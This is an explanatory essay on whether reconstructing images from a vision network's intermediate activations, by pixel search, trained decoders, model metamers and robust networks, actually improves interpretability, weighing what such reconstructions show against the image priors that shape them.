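# Whether reconstructing images from a network's intermediate activations improves interpretability

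## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An image-recognition network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each of many possible labels. In between, it computes hundreds of thousands of other numbers, layer by layer. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for, because the network's settings come from training. Interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for and how they lead to the label. With images, a tempting shortcut is to turn the numbers back into a picture and look at it. Researchers do this in two ways. *Feature inversion* takes the numbers that one image produced and returns an approximate copy of that image. *Activation maximisation* takes one part of the network and returns an image that makes that part's output as high as possible.

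What anyone learns from these pictures is less obvious. Tjoa and Guan (2019), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wrote partly for doctors who might have to rely on such tools. They grouped both techniques under "signal methods", meaning methods that observe how strongly neurons respond, and closed their discussion with six questions:

- What should researchers do with reconstructed images, and with images optimised to activate a neuron?
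- Given that researchers can approximately invert a network's signals, does this improve interpretability any further?
- The process that rebuilds an image has intermediate parts of its own, which may contain important information. Can anyone make use of them?
- Why would explaining the components of this "inverse space" be more useful than explaining the signals that the network computes on its way forward?
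- How do the intermediate signals in activation maximisation help to pin down the role of a group of neurons?
- Optimising a function with so many parameters gives non-unique solutions. If one run ends in a surreal blend of dog faces, might a small alteration yield some other strange image?

The question about inverse space is the hardest to avoid. Every prediction produces forward signals, whereas an inverse image requires extra computation and, as later sections explain, extra assumptions. There was also little evidence to draw on in 2019. Tjoa and Guan tabulated interpretability methods and marked those that had been tested in a human study. They marked none of the nine signal methods in the table.

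### How an image passes through a network

Most of the early work on inversion concerned convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies one that takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7 × 7 grid of weights for each colour. The network places a filter over a 7 × 7 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter by two pixels and repeats this across the image, so each filter produces a grid of sums.

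Rectification then replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling slides a 3 × 3 window over the grid and keeps only the largest of the nine numbers at each position. After a final contrast adjustment, the first layer outputs 96 grids of 55 × 55 numbers. Layer two applies its own filters to those grids, and so on up to layer five, which outputs 256 grids of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two more layers compute weighted sums of all their inputs, and a last step converts the results into one probability per class.

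Each of these stages is a *layer*, and each number that a layer outputs for a given image is an *activation*. A *unit* is whatever part of the layer a researcher chooses to study. The online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes a neuron, which is one position in one grid, from a channel, which is the whole grid that one filter produces. A unit can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. For example, the article adds a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic" to get a direction for black-and-white mosaics.

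*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which does not need convolutional filters. The network cuts an image into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network multiplies the 768 pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. A diagram in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows a small case in which nine patches and the class token give ten input vectors and ten output vectors.

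Each transformer layer then updates the vectors in two steps. An attention step adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and a small network processes each vector separately and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the classifier assigns the label using only the class token's vector. Here, an activation is one number in one vector, and a unit is usually one coordinate of the vectors or a learned direction in the vector space.

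### Why later layers discard detail

Part of the information loss comes from simple arithmetic. Rectification turns both −0.1 and −40 into zero. Max pooling over a window of nine entries outputs only the largest value, discarding the other eight and the position of the largest. Zeiler and Fergus note that max pooling has no inverse. A later layer cannot recover the lost information, because it computes only from the previous layer's output.

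Training also leads a network to discard information. A classifier should output "dog" whether the dog is on the left or right of the picture, in sun or in shade, so the dog's position and the lighting are of little use for the final output. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) connect this to inversion, explaining that viewpoint and illumination can't be recovered from a representation that stays the same when they change.

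The number of activations in a layer is a poor measure of how much information it has lost, though. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network outputs 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image contains. The smallest of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers uses 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, so it carries 151,296 numbers at every layer. That is slightly more than the image contains, so its size does not force it to drop anything. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) argues more generally that a layer can be abstract and still retain detail. Its activations may group images by object and still hold details such as the texture of fur. How much a particular layer drops therefore has to be measured, which is one use of inversion.

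### Notation

Here x is an image and f(x) is the full set of activations that x produces at a chosen layer, called that layer's *representation* of x. The activation of unit i is fᵢ(x). *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits a recognition network into a backbone, which computes features from the image, and a classifier that labels them. In those terms, f is the backbone up to the chosen layer. The survey reports that most interpretability research deals with the finished features and the classifier, and that study of the backbone itself is at an early stage.

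R is any procedure that turns activations into an image, and R(f(x)) is the *reconstruction*. R can be a step-by-step search for an image whose activations match f(x), or a *decoder*, a second network trained to map activations to images. Neither generally recovers x exactly, because many different images, called *pre-images* of f(x), can share the same activations. Choosing one requires an *image prior*, an assumption about what images look like that a person writes by hand or a model learns from data.

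### Reading activations without making an image

A *forward measurement* is any measurement a researcher takes of the activations while the network processes an input, without generating a new image. Three kinds are relevant to this question.

The *activation map* is the most direct way to show a network's activations as an image. For a convolutional channel, it is the grid of numbers that the channel outputs for one image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarges this grid to the size of the image and marks where the activation is unusually high, which takes a forward pass and no additional training. A follow-up paper on a network that classifies scenes, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), shows a photograph in which the marked region for one unit covers the heads of the people in it.

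A *probe* is a small model trained to read one stated property from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use linear classifiers, the simplest kind of probe, and compare a set of them to thermometers placed at different points in the network. Suppose the property is whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. A researcher records f(x) for many such photographs, trains the probe to output "lion" or "no lion" from those numbers alone, and tests it on new photographs. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a linear classifier can use.

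The third kind is the list of *top-activating real images*. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the images by how strongly each one activates a given unit, and looks at the top of the list. The 2020 team shows the top five images for several of the units it labels in the scene network. Unit 150 in that network's last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the scene labels used in training. Whole images can be too coarse for a vision transformer, where an early-layer feature may be active in a single patch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows the top-activating patches instead.

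In an *intervention*, the researcher changes an activation inside the network, rather than only measuring it, and records the effect on the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues set the output of chosen units to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and test how well it still recognises a scene such as a ski resort. Shu (2026) warns in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* against treating these forms of evidence as interchangeable. A probe may detect a property in a layer even if the network doesn't use that property, and an inverse image is not by itself a causal test.

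Shu gives a good reason for wanting an image. An activation records a state of the network, but its value does not show which structures in the input it responds to. *Network Dissection*, by Bau and colleagues, had earlier complained that visualisations reduce a network to "images which themselves must be interpreted", so the reader still has to decide what they mean. Both points seem right. Nobody can interpret 9,216 numbers just by looking at them, but a legible picture can still mislead its reader about the network.

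### Starting from an image and starting from a unit

Feature inversion and activation maximisation can look alike from outside, since both may adjust an image little by little until its activations meet some target. Mahendran and Vedaldi write them as one problem. Find the image x′ that minimises

prior(x′) + C · loss(x′),

where the first term is large for images that look unnatural and the constant C sets how much weight the target gets. For inversion the loss is the mismatch with the activations of a given image, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x)‖². For activation maximisation it is, up to a scaling factor, −fᵢ(x′), which falls as unit i becomes more active.

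The original image x appears in the first loss and is absent from the second. A reconstruction is therefore about one image at one layer. Replace a photograph of a fox with one of a building and R(f(x)) changes with it. If the reconstruction of the fox comes back grey, one may suspect that the layer did not keep colour, but this gives no clue to what unit 150 responds to. An *optimised image*, the product of activation maximisation, is about the unit, and no photograph need come into it. If it is full of wings, one may suspect that wings raise the activation of unit 150. It leaves open how much of any actual airplane photograph survives at that layer. (There are in-between cases. Mahendran and Vedaldi also invert selected components of a representation, which starts from an image and from particular units at once.)

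### Three senses in which an inverse image could help

"Improves interpretability" is too vague to test on its own. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) observes that researchers don't agree on what "interpretability" means. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) recommends that an evaluation match the claimed contribution, and people have made at least three different claims for reconstructed images.

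Testing whether a reconstruction shows what a layer retains requires no human subjects. The test compares the reconstruction R(f(x)) with the original image x to see what survived, such as colour, position or fine texture. The natural forward alternative is a probe, which covers only the property it was trained to detect, whereas a reconstruction might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. However, details filled in by the image prior can be mistaken for information the layer kept.

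**Letting a person predict a unit's response.** *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes forward simulation, a test in which participants are given an input and predict the model's output. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) applies the idea to parts of a network and measures how much strongly activating images help people predict activations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) sets a related task in which participants study images that strongly activate a unit, then pick which of two altered versions of a picture activates it more. The reasoning is that someone who understands what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict the effect of a change. In this sense of interpretability, the alternative to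 reconstructed images is a list of the real images that most activate the unit, which participants can study in the same way.

**Helping someone find and fix a fault.** Fan and colleagues include "reward" among their criteria for a good interpretation method, meaning gains such as better network design and training. They also describe a classifier that learns from photographs in which polar bears always appear with snow or ice, and so may come to rely on the snow. For an optimised image to help with this fault, someone has to notice snow in it, draw the right conclusion, and change the data or the network until it recognises a polar bear on rock. Testing the classifier on photographs of bears without snow is a strong alternative, because it would expose the same fault. Tjoa and Guan also worried that when a visual explanation is wrong, the method behind it may give no clue about how to correct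 the mistake.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A perfect reconstruction from a layer's activations would reproduce the original photograph. This would be strong evidence about what the layer retains, but it would not help anyone predict how unit 150 will respond to the next image. Someone could also learn to predict unit 150 very well and still have to switch it off to find out whether the network's labels depend on it.

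## Searching for an image that produces the same activations

The simplest way to invert a layer is to guess an image, see what activations it produces, and keep correcting the guess until they match the target. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this for every layer of a large recognition network, and later work has mostly kept their formula. The search looks for the image x′ that minimises

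‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x)‖² + λ · R(x′).

This is the inversion objective from the previous section, with the adjustable weight λ on the image-prior penalty R instead of on the mismatch. No term compares x′ directly with the original photograph x, so the photograph affects the search only through the layer's activations.

### The loop and its penalties

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, record f(x) at the chosen layer, and set the photograph aside.
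2. Fill x′ with random noise.
3. Run x′ through the network and calculate the total above.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each pixel would alter that total. This is backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the pixels change.
5. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and add 90% of the previous shift so that the search keeps its momentum.
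6. Repeat from step 3 for a few hundred rounds, then continue with steps a tenth of the size until the total stops falling.

The penalty R has two parts. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting their mean, and becomes enormous if any pixel strays far outside the normal range of brightness. The other is *total variation*, which compares each pixel with the neighbour to its right and the neighbour below:

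Σ [ (x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2).

The penalty is zero for a flat grey image and very high for television static. With the exponent β set to 1, a sharp jump in brightness is penalized no more than a gradual slope of the same height, and the search produced isolated bright spikes at the positions that the network samples. Setting β = 2 penalizes large jumps more heavily, which removed the spikes but also blurred the edges of objects.

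These rules describe photographs in general and contain nothing specific to dogs or flamingos. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder for the same job, which learns its prior from example images instead. Researchers still use hand-written priors. *Hypersolid* (2026) visualises what its network retains with a pixel search and a total-variation penalty. The search starts from a 28 × 28 pixel canvas and enlarges it in stages to 224 × 224, taking 4,000 steps at each of five sizes and randomly shifting the image by up to 32 pixels. The small starting canvas and the shifting are also assumptions about what the image should look like, although they don't appear as penalties in the formula.

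### What survived at each depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from the activations after each of the 20 processing steps in a close copy of AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. They used 100 photographs that the network was not trained on, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

Reconstructions from the first few steps are essentially the original photograph. They grow blurrier through the convolutional layers but remain photographically faithful. They change more in the fully connected layers, where every activation depends on the whole image. From 4,096 activations there, the search produces a composition of parts that are similar to the original's but not identical. Some of these parts are still identifiable in reconstructions from the final 1,000 class scores. When a picture of a flamingo is reconstructed from the last layers, the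 result shows several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and scales, which suggests that these layers retain little about how many there were or where they stood. An abstract pattern that belonged to none of the network's classes also left distinctive traces at every depth.

The same search can reconstruct images from part of a layer. AlexNet's early layers contain two groups of channels that do not exchange information, and Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from each group separately. The images from one group showed coarse colour, while those from the other showed fine detail in brightness. Nobody had designed the network to separate the two. Results like this make inversion attractive because nobody had to decide in advance to look for colour.

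Their reported error is the distance between f(x′) and f(x), divided by the average distance between the activations of two different test photographs. It measures how well the search matched the activations, so a picture can have a low error and still look nothing like the original. At their preferred settings, the average error was 10.0% for the first layer, whose reconstructions look nearly perfect, and 8.5% for the last, whose reconstructions are jumbles of parts.

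Those settings also differed by depth. The total-variation weight was 0.5 for the network's first six steps, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose these values partly by eye because they wanted "visually meaningful" images. When they lowered the weight considerably for the deep layers, the search still matched the activations very accurately, but the results barely resembled natural images. The penalty therefore accounts for much of how the deep reconstructions look.

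### Why the penalty can choose the answer

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer outputs only their sum. If the original image is (0.9, 0.1), bright on the left and dark on the right, the target activation is 1. Every image with x₁ + x₂ = 1 produces that activation, including (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

Without a penalty, the starting point determines which matching image the search returns. Both pixels affect the output equally, so each step changes them by the same amount. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.6) ends at (0.3, 0.7), with the brighter pixel on the wrong side.

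Now add the penalty 0.01(x₁² + x₂²), which favours dark images. The search minimises

(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + 0.01(x₁² + x₂²).

The two pixels play identical roles, so at the minimum they have the same value t. Setting the derivative of (2t − 1)² + 0.02t² to zero gives 8.04t = 4, so the minimum is at about (0.4975, 0.4975), a uniform grey. The total is 0.0082 for the original image and 0.0050 for the grey one, so a search that started at the original would move away from it. With a different penalty, 0.01((x₁ − 1)² + x₂²), which favours a bright left pixel, the search returns exactly (1, 0). The layer's output was the same in both cases and fixed the sum of the pixels, at least approximately, while the penalty determined the difference between them.

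Repeating the search from several random starts does not reliably separate what the layer encodes from what the prior adds. Differences between the results do show that the layer doesn't fully determine the image, but whatever the results have in common may come from the prior. With the first penalty, for example, every start leads to the same grey image, in which all the pixels are equal, although the layer carries no information about whether they are.

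Large networks have the same problem. Shu notes that the starting point, the penalty and the path of the search together determine which of many pre-images the search finds, and shows three searches whose images match the target activations about equally well but are only weakly related to the source image. Shu's method avoids the search by tracing the activation back through the network.

### Whether people recognise the matches

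To see how much the activations determine on their own, one can drop the penalty and check whether people recognise the result. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) did this for image and speech networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. They called the results *model metamers*, after the vision science term for stimuli that differ physically but look the same. People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep ones.

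In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger version. They took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, boat and keyboard. For each photograph and each network stage they studied, they started from noise and searched for 24,000 steps without any penalty. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of images, and the network put it in the same category as the photograph.

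Participants then saw a metamer or an ordinary photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and clicked one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. On ordinary photographs, people scored about 89% in a laboratory pilot, and the online participants did at least as well.

All ten networks with standard training tested this way showed the same pattern. Human recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and ended near chance, while the networks continued to classify them correctly. Many metamers from the late stages look like noise. The activations for the metamer and the original image typically had a correlation close to 1, so poor optimisation does not explain the pattern. Networks trained without category labels and networks trained to rely less on texture produced similar results.

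A late layer still carries information about the object, since the network uses its activations to classify the image correctly. But the metamers show that these activations don't specify a picture a person would recognise.

The flamingo parts in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions may have come partly from the penalties they used. Feather and colleagues tested the same penalties on a standard AlexNet and found that they made its metamers easier to recognise, though still far harder to recognise than real photographs. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of the 400 images from the first stage met the matching criteria.

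A smoothness penalty contains no information about flamingos, so the flamingo shapes in the reconstruction must come from the activations. The penalty excludes the vast number of noisy images that match the activations just as well. A penalised reconstruction therefore supports the claim that if the input was a fairly smooth image, it probably contained shapes like these. This is useful to know about a network that mostly processes photographs, but it is a weaker claim than that the layer stores a flamingo.

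*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of penalty can change the conclusion. In one test, people judged whether a reconstruction looked more like the target photograph or the random noise the search started from. With no penalty, they chose the photograph for only 5.33% of reconstructions from a standard ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. With penalties that favour natural-looking images, reconstructions from the same network had some of the photograph's colour patterns. Nanda and colleagues then wrote a penalty that rewards looking *different* from the photograph. For every network they tried, they found images that matched the photograph's activations but looked nothing like it.

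They recommend searching without a penalty when comparing networks with human vision. That makes sense for their purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn from looking at a reconstruction, because unpenalised images from deep layers are often illegible.

The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats as equivalent, then had other networks classify both these images and metamers. It reports that, for late layers of standard networks, the other networks classified these images far more accurately than the metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the original photograph. An illegible metamer is therefore only one example of what a network treats as equivalent, and it may not be representative.

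Fewer images qualify when a match is required in several networks at once. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted one image for ten steps against each of several networks in turn, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. Late-layer metamers were unrecognisable when made from a single convolutional network or from four vision transformers together, but recognisable when made from four different convolutional networks together. This fits an observation by Feather and colleagues that other networks also usually fail to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, which means that much of what those metamers depend on is peculiar to one network. However, a recognisable image from an ensemble shows what its networks share, so it is less useful for explaining any one of them.

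### Networks that are easier to invert

Another option is to change the network. In ordinary training, a network learns to give the right label to each training image. In *adversarial training*, it learns to give the right label to the worst nearby version of each image. Formally, training chooses the weights that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, label),

where δ is a small change to the pixels and ε limits its size. The result is a *robust* network, one that small, deliberately harmful changes to an image are less likely to fool.

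In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues inverted both kinds of ResNet-50 without any penalty. They altered one photograph until its activations in the layer just before the class scores nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. With the standard network, the altered picture usually still looked like the first photograph, but with the robust network it came to resemble the second, whichever photograph the search started from. The robust network also did this for objects from classes absent from the training data.

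Part of the reason is that if small changes to the pixels barely move the activations, the search has to make large, visible changes to reach the target. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the pixels could move, the search still got close to the target on the standard network, but on the robust network it failed until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. They suggest that for robust networks, similar activations may require similar content.

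Later evidence shows that this claim goes too far. In the test by Nanda and colleagues, people matched 99.5% of unpenalised reconstructions from a robust ResNet-50 to the right photograph, which supports the main finding. But when the search included a penalty for looking similar to the target, it also found images that shared the robust network's activations and looked nothing like the target. Ordinary searches on robust networks rarely find such images.

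Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in all five robust vision networks that they first tested. Training on random changes of the same size gave no such benefit. Late-stage metamers were still not fully recognisable, and the scores overstate how recognisable they were, because people choosing among 16 icons can beat chance even with badly distorted images. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

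The main limitation for interpretability is that the clear reconstructions come from the robust network. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior on what a network learns, so the assumption about images is now in the weights instead of the search. If a hospital uses a standard network, reconstructions from a robust network trained on the same scans do not show what the hospital's network retains.

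### Many activation vectors for one image

Many images can produce the same activations. Onoo and colleagues studied the reverse question of how far one can move the activations and still get the same image back. They recorded f(x) for 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise to the activations, and searched for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones.

They measured every distance as one minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect correlation and 1 means none. A reconstruction counted as a success if its pixels were within 0.1 of the original's. The *representation size* of an image at a layer is the largest distance that the noise can push the activations while the reconstruction still succeeds. Its average values for VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, were:

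| Where the noise was added | Representation size (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Directly to the pixels, with no network | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| First layer of block 1 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| First layer of block 2 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| First layer of block 3 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
| First layer of block 4 | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| First layer of block 5 | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

The early values are remarkable because, by the formula Onoo and colleagues used to set the noise, a distance of 0.7 means noise with about ten times the variance of the activations. The likely explanation is redundancy. Suppose a layer outputs 100 copies of one pixel value and someone adds independent noise to each copy. No image can produce 100 different copies, so the search finds the value closest to all of them, which is their average, and most of the noise cancels. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 100 artificial neurons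 that all respond to a single number. In VGG19, redundancy appears to run out in the deeper layers, and in block 4 the result varies greatly between photographs.

The measure also depends on the search method. Onoo and colleagues generated each image with a *deep image prior*, an untrained network whose structure makes smooth images easier to produce than noisy ones. The first row of the table shows that the prior removes a fair amount of noise without VGG19, but this can't account for the values in the first three blocks. They also repeated the inversions on pixels directly, and say that their findings hold without the prior.

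I am more cautious about their result that images of pure random noise had a representation size of zero at every layer.

They take it as a sign that the measure reflects how well the network has learned to handle an image. But an image prior that suppresses fine noise makes it hard to reproduce an image made only of fine noise, so the zero may result from the search rather than from VGG19.

Their results on CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, raise a similar problem. Inversion with the deep image prior was unstable there and often returned a rectangle of a single colour, whatever the layer. A blank rectangle could mean that the layer retained nothing or that the search failed. Running the blank image through the network helps to tell which. If its activations are far from the target, the search failed and the image is not evidence about the layer.

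Together with the metamers, these results undermine the assumption that each activation vector has a single content. Images that look nothing alike can share a vector, and a search can often recover an image from vectors far from the one it produced. Onoo and colleagues accept this and define what a vector represents by what a stated procedure can recover from it. The content then depends on the procedure, which in their case is a 10,000-step search that is not part of the network. VGG19's next layer computes directly from the noisy activations, so the network may assign a different label even when the search recovers the photograph almost perfectly.

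## Training a decoder to turn activations into images

The search in the previous section starts again from noise for every photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox did the slow computation in advance. They ran a large collection of photographs through a fixed network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a decoder to turn each set of activations back into its photograph. The trained decoder reconstructs an image in one pass, which takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

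The search minimises the difference between activations, whereas decoder training minimises the difference between the output's pixels and the original photograph's, averaged over the whole collection. Training doesn't require the output to have the same activations as the original. A decoder's output is therefore an estimate of the original photograph, based on the activations and on what photographs are usually like.

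### Why squared error produces blur

The simplest decoder D learns by minimising the average of ‖x − D(f(x))‖² over the training images. Take one activation vector a, and consider only the images that produce it. The decoder has to return the same picture c for all of them, because a is its only input. If m is the average of these images, then for any choice of c

average of ‖x − c‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖².

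The cross term disappears because the differences x − m average to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = m. So the best possible decoder returns the average of all images compatible with the activations, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the layer outputs only x₁ + x₂. Suppose real images are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), equally often. Both produce an activation of 1, so a decoder trained to minimise squared error returns their average, (0.5, 0.5), an image that never occurs. Its squared error is 0.32 every time. A decoder that always returned (0.9, 0.1) would be exactly right half the time, but its error would be 1.28 the other half, or 0.64 on average. Training on squared error therefore produces the grey image rather than a sharp one that is sometimes wrong.

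The remaining 0.32 is the first term in the equation, the variance among images that the layer does not distinguish. The average of these images is blurry only where they differ, so blur measures what the layer has discarded.

But the measure also depends on the training images. If (0.9, 0.1) were nine times as common as (0.1, 0.9), the same decoder would return (0.82, 0.18), and its average error would fall to about 0.12. The picture would look much sharper even though the layer still kept only the sum. A real decoder is also imperfect, so some of the blur may come from the decoder rather than from information the layer discarded.

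### What survives in AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for the last layer takes 1,000 class scores, passes them through three fully connected layers, and doubles the image's width and height five times to reach 128 × 128 pixels.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very similar to the original but lose fine detail with depth. The error increases most between the last convolutional layer, CONV5, and the first fully connected layer, FC6, where it roughly doubles. Reconstructions from FC6 onward are blurry, but the colours and rough positions of large objects are still recognisable even in those made from the class scores.

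Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had returned sharper pictures from the same layers, but with the wrong colour and position. This is compatible with the decoder's results. If a deep layer responds only weakly to colour, a wrong colour adds almost nothing to the search's mismatch term, so the smoothness penalty or the random start can determine the colour in the picture. A decoder trained on many image–activation pairs can learn to use even a faint trace of colour. A search's failure to recover a property is therefore poor evidence that the layer lost it.

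A layer can lose detail because it has too few activations to hold it or because classification doesn't need it. To separate these causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's layers and the decoder together as an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained only to reconstruct the input. The layer sizes stayed the same, so the difference in error between the autoencoder and the original AlexNet estimates how much detail is lost to the classification objective. The autoencoder's error was much lower, and it recovered the image almost perfectly from CONV5. Its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than those from the original AlexNet.

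These errors reflect more than how much information a layer contains about the image. The autoencoders did better from the fourth convolutional layer than from the first, even though the fourth layer computes everything from the first and so can't contain more about the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the deeper network had learned a better prior.

Replacing every non-zero activation in AlexNet's FC6 layer with the same positive number before decoding hardly affected the reconstruction, but setting a random half of them to zero damaged it considerably. Almost all the information the decoder could use was therefore in which units were active. The autoencoders were very sensitive to the same changes, so this on–off code seems to come from how AlexNet was trained.

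### Ranking networks by how well they reconstruct

If blur measures what a layer discards, training the same kind of decoder on different networks should make them comparable. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* for vision transformers that other systems use as image encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, followed by layers that enlarge the result to image size. They trained it with squared error on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept the encoder fixed.

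The main comparison is between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share an architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images, and produce consistent outputs for different views of the same image. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested both at 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels. To score a reconstruction, they ran it and the original photograph through a third network, either CLIP or a larger SigLIP2, and measured the cosine similarity of the two outputs.

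SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at every resolution, regardless of which network scored them. The largest p-value was 0.0002, at 384 pixels with SigLIP2 as the scorer. A low p-value suggests that the difference isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure its size. The similarity scores appear only as bars in a chart.

Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which is plausible. But SigLIP2 added several objectives at once, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. The two models were also trained on different data, SigLIP on the English part of a dataset and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part.

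Reconstructions also improved with resolution. A likely reason is that a 16 × 16 patch of a larger image covers a smaller piece of the scene, which is easier to describe. The number of activations per pixel does not explain the improvement, because each patch contains 768 colour values and produces 768 activations at every resolution. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, because the SigLIP2 scorer works at 256 pixels, and shrinking a 512-pixel reconstruction hides its small errors.

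They then ranked a wider group, including five versions of CLIP, the self-supervised DINOv2 and the segmentation network SAM. Encoders with large inputs did well, among them SAM at 1,024 pixels and InternViT at 448, and so did those trained on image-based tasks. These properties overlap, because all the CLIP versions were trained mainly on captions and also had the smallest input, 224 pixels. InternViT also has about three and a half times as many parameters as the CLIP versions. The ranking can help someone choose an encoder, but it does not show why one encoder keeps more image information than another.

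Allakhverdov and colleagues note that no decoder can undo an encoder that maps different images to the same activations, and that a decoder may produce implausible images from activations unlike those in its training set. They also scaled every patch's activation vector to length one before decoding, so the results leave out whatever the lengths encode.

### Drawing many images from the same activations

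If the two-pixel images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) produce the same activations, a squared-error decoder returns their average, which is grey. A *sampling decoder* learns the whole distribution of images that could have produced the activations, so it returns each of the two half of the time. Unlike the grey average, several samples together would show that one side is always bright and that the layer has lost which side it is.

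Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, built an early decoder of this kind for small networks. It generates an image one pixel value at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, using the activations and the pixel values it has already generated. They trained it to maximise the probability it assigns to the true image.

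One experiment shows the advantage. It used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits that had been randomly shifted, rotated and stretched. Before its fully connected layer, the network kept only the largest value from each channel, discarding its position. The squared-error reconstructions from the fully connected layer were illegible smears. In the samples, the digit's position varied but its rotation and style stayed the same. The layer had lost little besides the position, and the squared-error reconstructions were blurred because they averaged over possible positions.

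Because this decoder assigns probabilities, it also gives a number for how much a layer retains. *Mutual information*, I(x; f(x)), is the reduction in uncertainty about the image from knowing its activations:

I(x; f(x)) ≥ H(x) + average of log p_D(x | f(x)),

where H(x) is the uncertainty about the image beforehand and p_D is the decoder's probability. An imperfect decoder can only make the right-hand side too small. By this estimate, keeping only the largest value from each channel cost the digit network about 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. The measure doesn't always follow the eye. In ordinary networks it fell most between the first and second convolutional layers, where the samples barely changed. Fine pixel detail contains a lot of information that people hardly notice.

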